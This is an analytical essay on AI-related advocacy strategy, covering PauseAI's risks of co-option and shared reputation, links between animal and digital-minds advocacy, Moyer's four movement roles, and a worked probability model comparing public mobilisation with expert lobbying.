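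### Research before a public campaign

Some people who care about AI rights would postpone both public mobilisation and expert lobbying, and build an academic field first. Harris cites Anthis and Paez (2021) for the view that giving sentient AI moral consideration may be important for preventing large-scale suffering. Harris describes academic field-building as a useful first step towards that goal that a small group can realistically take.

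The history that Harris tells gives some reason to think so. Researchers interested in AI rights often seemed unaware of one another's work. In 2007, for example, the author of an article on robot servants called the subject strangely neglected, but had missed most of the existing writing on legal rights for machines. Simply putting such people in touch could help. Harris suggests four ways to increase interest further:

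- copying the publication strategies of the most successful earlier contributors
- engaging more with neighbouring academic fields and debates
- creating specialist journals, conferences and research institutions
- exploring legal rights for artificial entities in more detail.

None of these requires public support. They could also improve a later campaign, because advocates who ask politicians to protect digital minds have to say which systems might suffer and what would help them. Nobody can yet say either with much confidence.

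In a related complaint, a critic argues in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* that PauseAI copies the climate movement even though scientists have reached no comparable consensus about AI risk. The critic compares its protests to an Extinction Rebellion demonstration in the mid-nineteenth century. That comparison looks much weaker after September 2026. WYSO reports that many but not all AI researchers share some version of Coxon's concerns, and that OpenAI's chief scientist is among those who say the race must slow down or stop.

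The complaint is more serious for digital minds, because experts still disagree about whether any computer could feel anything. It has little force for hens, because the uncertainty is mostly about how AI will affect them and what advocates should ask companies to do.

Delaying a campaign for digital minds also has a downside. American legislators have already introduced bills to deny AI systems personhood, and groups with chatbot leaders will talk to journalists whether or not researchers are ready. But researchers can answer a journalist or testify about a bill without first starting a mass movement.

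### How others could take over a movement

In an online discussion of PauseAI's plans in 2026, one commenter passed on an objection about co-option from a private group chat. Co-option happens when people take over a movement's support and use it for other ends.

1. A campaign against AI gathers a large number of people who want something done.
2. The campaigners who gather them are not highly skilled political operators.
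3. Skilled operators tend to take control of political support that nobody equally skilled is guarding.
4. Therefore the support will probably serve whatever those operators want, which may be worse than having no campaign.

The commenter's example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States set up in 1887 to protect the public from powerful railway companies. The commenter tentatively suggested that the railways ended up using it to suppress competition. Historians have long disagreed about how much the railways controlled the commission.

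In the AI version, companies form a consortium to regulate themselves, which gets a seat on the panel that decides which research to allow. They then use the panel to block everybody else's research while continuing their own. Even an international treaty might contain an exemption for "safety research" broad enough to cover building a superintelligence.

A volunteer director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. Some of those members could reasonably think they had won if the government gave artists better copyright protection.

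Others replied that a critic must compare a co-opted campaign with no campaign at all. They argued that if one consortium controlled all advanced research, at least fewer companies would be racing. The commenter answered that the outcome could still be worse, because the surviving companies would be more powerful and harder to regulate, or China might be left as the only leader.

Lobbying faces much the same danger. The railway example is about a regulator, and companies can capture a regulator whether voters or experts asked for it. They can also win concessions in ordinary bargaining. Leicht describes a draft of the Great American AI Act, presented by two members of Congress in June 2026, that would turn the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law. In exchange, it would override many state laws on AI, as the industry had long wanted. This may be a good bargain, but it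 shows that companies can gain from new rules without taking over a protest movement.

The commenter thought private efforts had some natural protection against co-option, perhaps because fewer people can see and seize them. The commenter still supported campaigning for a halt, and did not think co-option was likely or harmful enough to outweigh the benefits.

PauseAI accepted that co-option was a real threat to a badly organised movement, and described several protections:

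- a demand clear enough that people would notice if someone changed it, backed by careful drafting from policy groups
- power divided between the centre and the chapters, so that nobody could take over the whole movement by capturing one part
- training that teaches volunteers to expect companies to say they are already doing what the movement wants
- independence from political parties.

In an example from one chapter, a volunteer suggested ethical investment guidelines that would account for a company's contribution to catastrophic risk. When someone raised the idea at a meeting of national chapters, a representative with climate campaigning experience saw within minutes that companies could exploit it through a sham consortium, and gave examples from greenwashing, in which firms exaggerate how much they do for the environment.

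That is an encouraging sign about the people at the meeting, but it mostly protects PauseAI's own decisions. A minister can still announce that she has dealt with voters' concerns about AI without asking PauseAI. The federation's charter helps a little, because PauseAI Global asks for a pause until binding international safety standards are in place, and a promise by four company heads clearly does not meet that demand.

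Those four heads gave the public a practical test in September. The digital rights group Fight for the Future summed up its response in the title of its statement, *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). PauseAI could make that kind of judgement easier by publishing, in advance, a list of what would not count as a pause. The list might include any voluntary promise without inspectors and any pause that exempts a company's own safety research.

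Sentience-focused groups would find such a list harder to write because their aims are broader. A poultry company could claim to be using AI for animals because its cameras spot sick chickens sooner, even if the same system lets it pack more chickens into each shed. An animal group's demand for a limit on the number of birds per shed would be much harder to misrepresent.

### Sharing a name and a reputation

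A movement can also suffer for things its leaders did not do. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the man had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack, and its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* repeats that violence is morally wrong and contrary to the group's aims.

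Journalists still looked into PauseAI because of those posts. They also took a new interest in Stop AI's earlier protests against OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). A lobbying group with ten staff and no public chat server is much less exposed to this risk. PauseAI could check messages more carefully, but if it recruits thousands of strangers online, it cannot know what each of them will do.

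In late summer 2026, in a dispute over a leader's conduct, PauseAI told supporters that it no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US. It said people should criticise harmful actions without attacking anyone's character, and that such attacks conflicted with its commitment to nonviolence.

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, openly criticises people who join or defend AI companies. In a June interview with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she said she had called one new Anthropic employee a sellout. According to commenters on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, she thinks the situation is an emergency and that polite criticism is too easy to ignore. They say she also thinks an angry confrontation can be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and that public criticism brings in donations and recruits.

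One commenter replied that none of these reasons shows that her approach changes what the public will accept, and that harsh moral condemnation does not seem to have worked well for animal advocates. Others defended her, arguing that campaigners must be able to judge whether a company head is trustworthy, and that people's actions are some of the best evidence of their character. They have a point, because PauseAI's rule is too strict if it would stop a group from saying that someone who has broken several promises may break the next one.

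But Elmore's approach makes it harder for mobilisers and experts to help each other. She has called for "Nuremberg trials" of AI company employees, including safety researchers. Some commenters thought this sounded like a call to punish them under laws that did not exist when they acted, while others said that asking for a trial is not asking for violence. Either way, safety researchers at Anthropic, whose papers a pause group might want to show politicians, are less likely to help people who want to put them on trial. Someone who works on AI policy also complained that Elmore had attacked staff at an organisation that lobbies Congress for AI safety.

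The two organisations' similar names made the dispute worse. PauseAI had itself presented PauseAI US on its website as one of its national organisations, and listed Elmore with the heads of its chapters. One person hesitated to join PauseAI UK, thinking that PauseAI endorsed Elmore's approach. Another had disliked PauseAI for about a year because of PauseAI US's actions. These are only individual reports, but they show why a line explaining that two organisations are separate may not reach the people who confuse them.

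Changing a name would solve the problem more reliably. Commenters suggested that PauseAI could rename itself, or that a funder could help Elmore start a differently named group if she gave up the current name. Neither had happened by October, when Elmore was still executive director of PauseAI US, according to Shapira's *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Americans who want to volunteer ask PauseAI how soon it will expand into the United States, join PauseAI US despite its flaws, or try Stop the AI Race.

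### Whether to link animals with digital minds

Animal advocacy groups and digital minds groups face the same problem of shared reputation. Bar thinks they should form one field with people who work for humans. They want to meet many of the same company employees and could share what they learn. They also share some research questions, such as whether AI systems that can feel would behave more ethically than those that cannot. If they work separately, each group may repeat the other's mistakes.

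Some researchers on artificial sentience recommend good private relations with animal advocates but not a complete public merger. Animal advocacy is better established, but it has its own opponents and reputation. A politician from a farming area might listen to a proposal to test AI systems for signs of sentience, then lose interest on learning that its supporters also want to close chicken farms. Conversely, a campaign to get hens out of cages might look less serious if its leaders also advocated for chatbots.

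The groups can get most of the benefits of cooperation without sharing a name. They can keep attending the same conferences and exchanging research while each makes its own requests. They should not hide their links, because a journalist who discovered hidden links might make an ordinary friendship look like a secret campaign. If someone asks, a group for digital minds can say that it works with animal advocates on some questions.

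Joining a coalition centred on humans would be harder. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is about keeping humans in charge of AI, and its signatories include PauseAI, ControlAI, a teachers' union, an actors' union and the Institute for Family Studies. An animal group could agree that humans should stay in charge and still ask them to treat animals better. A group that wanted rights for AI systems would have more trouble, since some of its future demands might limit what humans could do with those systems.

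### Moyer's four roles

PauseAI's leaders hope that organisations can avoid many of these conflicts by doing different jobs. They use a scheme from *Doing Democracy* (2001), by the campaign strategist Bill Moyer. Moyer thought a movement needs people in four roles to last, and tends to stall if one is unfilled or crowds out the others.

| Role | What people in it do | How PauseAI applies it to AI |
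|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Understand the problem and make concern about it seem normal | Science educators, respected experts, researchers who resign from AI companies |
| Rebel | Force the issue onto the public agenda through opposition and defiance | Groups that build on general anti-AI feeling |
| Change agent | Educate and organise citizens, and build coalitions | PauseAI |
| Reformer | Brief politicians and draft policy | ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |

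Under Moyer's scheme, organisers and lobbyists need each other, so a funder who pays only for lobbyists leaves a gap. PauseAI's leaders admit that the scheme is only a practitioner's rule of thumb. It is weak evidence for dividing the work this way.

The roles are so broad that almost any large movement, including those that failed, will have someone in each. To test the scheme, a researcher would have to define the roles in advance and compare movements that had all four with similar ones that lacked one. The agreement not to clone humans already looks like an exception, since it had no mass movement behind it.

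An organisation need not stick to one role, even if every movement needs all four. ControlAI briefs politicians but also gets citizens to write letters, and PauseAI's German chapter has briefed dozens of members of the Bundestag. Funders also can't use the scheme to work out how much of each role a movement needs. A movement with a hundred organisers and one overworked lobbyist has filled both roles, but it would probably gain more from a second lobbyist than from another organiser.

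However, politicians need to know who speaks for a movement. Otherwise, even those who want to meet its demands might have to guess what they are. A commenter on PauseAI's plans said that during the American civil rights movement, political leaders knew whom to call to learn what campaigners wanted. PauseAI's German chapter has a main lobbyist to fill this role, who also works closely with ControlAI.

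### When a decision needs both, and when either will do

Much of the dispute depends on whether public pressure and expert conviction are complements or substitutes. They are complements if having more of one makes the other more useful, and substitutes if it makes the other less useful.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose the chance that enough experts and officials are convinced is *a* = 0.6, the chance that there is enough public pressure is *b* = 0.1, and the two are independent. If a decision needs both, the chance of success is *a* × *b*. If either is enough, it is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), because the campaign fails only when both are missing.

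| | Chance at the start | After adding 0.1 to public pressure | After adding 0.1 to expert conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision needs both | 0.06 | 0.12 (gain of 0.06) | 0.07 (gain of 0.01) |
| Either is enough | 0.64 | 0.68 (gain of 0.04) | 0.73 (gain of 0.09) |

When a decision needs both public pressure and expert conviction, a group should usually work on whichever is scarcer. Convincing one more official does little good if there is almost no public pressure. When either is enough, convincing experts helps more in this example, because it makes a difference whenever public pressure is missing, which is 90% of the time. Adding public pressure makes a difference only when experts are unconvinced, which is 40% of the time.

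A group may not know whether a decision needs both public pressure and expert conviction. If *w* is the probability that it does, the expected gain from more public pressure is 0.06*w* + 0.04(1 − *w*), and the gain from more expert conviction is 0.01*w* + 0.09(1 − *w*). These are equal when *w* is 0.5, so with these numbers a group should choose mobilisation if it thinks the decision more likely than not needs both, and lobbying otherwise.

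That assumes both improvements cost the same, which is unlikely. If the decision needs both, mobilisation is the better buy as long as it costs less than six times as much as lobbying for the same increase. If either is enough, mobilisation is the better buy only if it costs less than half as much. Gates thinks the time left to slow AI down is probably short and that grassroots work takes time. Together these views favour funding groups that already have volunteers over starting new ones.

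The same numbers apply to the worry about polarisation. Suppose a campaign adds 0.1 to public pressure but annoys some experts. If the decision needs both public pressure and expert conviction, the campaign still helps unless it lowers expert conviction from 0.6 to below 0.3. If either is enough, a reduction of just over 0.05 cancels the benefit. A public campaign is therefore much riskier when persuading experts might have worked by itself.

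Real decisions are more complicated than this example. Public pressure can convince experts, as it may have done in September, and a co-opted movement can push for the wrong decision. But the example can help people who disagree about tactics focus on whether a particular decision-maker could and would act without voters' support.

### A treaty, a training run and a law

A pause treaty probably needs both public mobilisation and expert lobbying. Company heads can choose to slow down for a while, but a treaty binds governments, and under American law it needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Senators who expected voters to punish them would be unlikely to support it, even after good briefings. Without expert support, nobody would know how to check that countries were complying. Expert concern seems to have grown faster than organised public pressure, so this example favours mobilisation.

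Pressure has to reach the right governments. One possible donor hesitated to give to PauseAI because it does not operate in the United States or China, where companies build the most advanced AI. The donor guessed that a treaty would be about three times as likely to succeed if proposed by American rather than Australian policymakers, but admitted having no evidence for the figure. An Australian volunteer replied that Australia has fairly good relations with Washington and is a major trading partner of China.

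If the guess is right and the same penalty applies to public pressure, the gain of 0.06 falls to 0.02 in a country like Australia. That is still twice the gain from more expert conviction, but the advantage disappears if organising costs more than twice as much. Pressure inside the United States would be worth more. An employee of PauseAI US says its top priority is now getting volunteers across the country to meet congressional staff in their home districts. These meetings combine pressure from voters with direct persuasion in one of the two countries that matter most.

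80,000 Hours argues that the American government could stop the race fairly easily if it made doing so a top priority, because only a few thousand people have the necessary skills and a handful of factories make the chips. It thinks AI risk would first have to be one of the country's top two or three concerns. The issue ranks 22nd, so a group that chooses mobilisation should expect to need either several years or another alarming event.

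Animal welfare in model training is different because a small team at one company can adopt a test or change the training data without asking voters. Either sympathetic staff or customer demand might be enough, and sympathetic staff are easier for a small group to find. Lobbying is the better choice here, and a loud campaign could do harm by drawing opposition from meat producers or irritating users.

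The choice changes if a request would cost the company a lot of money. Suppose advocates asked an AI company to turn down a large contract to run chicken farms. Its staff might agree, but its managers would probably want evidence that customers or investors cared too. Advocates would then need both sympathetic insiders and outside pressure, and could start with the company's employees before trying to organise the public.

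For digital minds, the best approach depends on what advocates ask for. Anthropic let Claude end abusive conversations even though no mass campaign had pushed for it, so convincing experts can be enough for small steps that are easy for a company to take. A law requiring every company to test for signs of sentience would probably need both expert and public support, and it now has little of either.

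If *a* and *b* were both 0.1, the chance of such a law would be 0.01. Raising one of them to 0.2 would increase that chance only to 0.02, but raising both to 0.2 would increase it to 0.04. Good research might raise both, since clearer evidence about which systems could suffer would give experts a reason to act and the public something definite to support. Organising the public before that evidence exists could backfire, because people who fear sentient machines may prefer banning them to protecting them.

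Sometimes a group advocating for digital minds will have to act before the research is ready. If a state legislature schedules a vote on a bill to deny AI systems personhood, there will be no time to build public support. A philosopher and a lawyer could still ask legislators to add a sentence saying that the bill does not prevent future laws against cruelty to AI systems.
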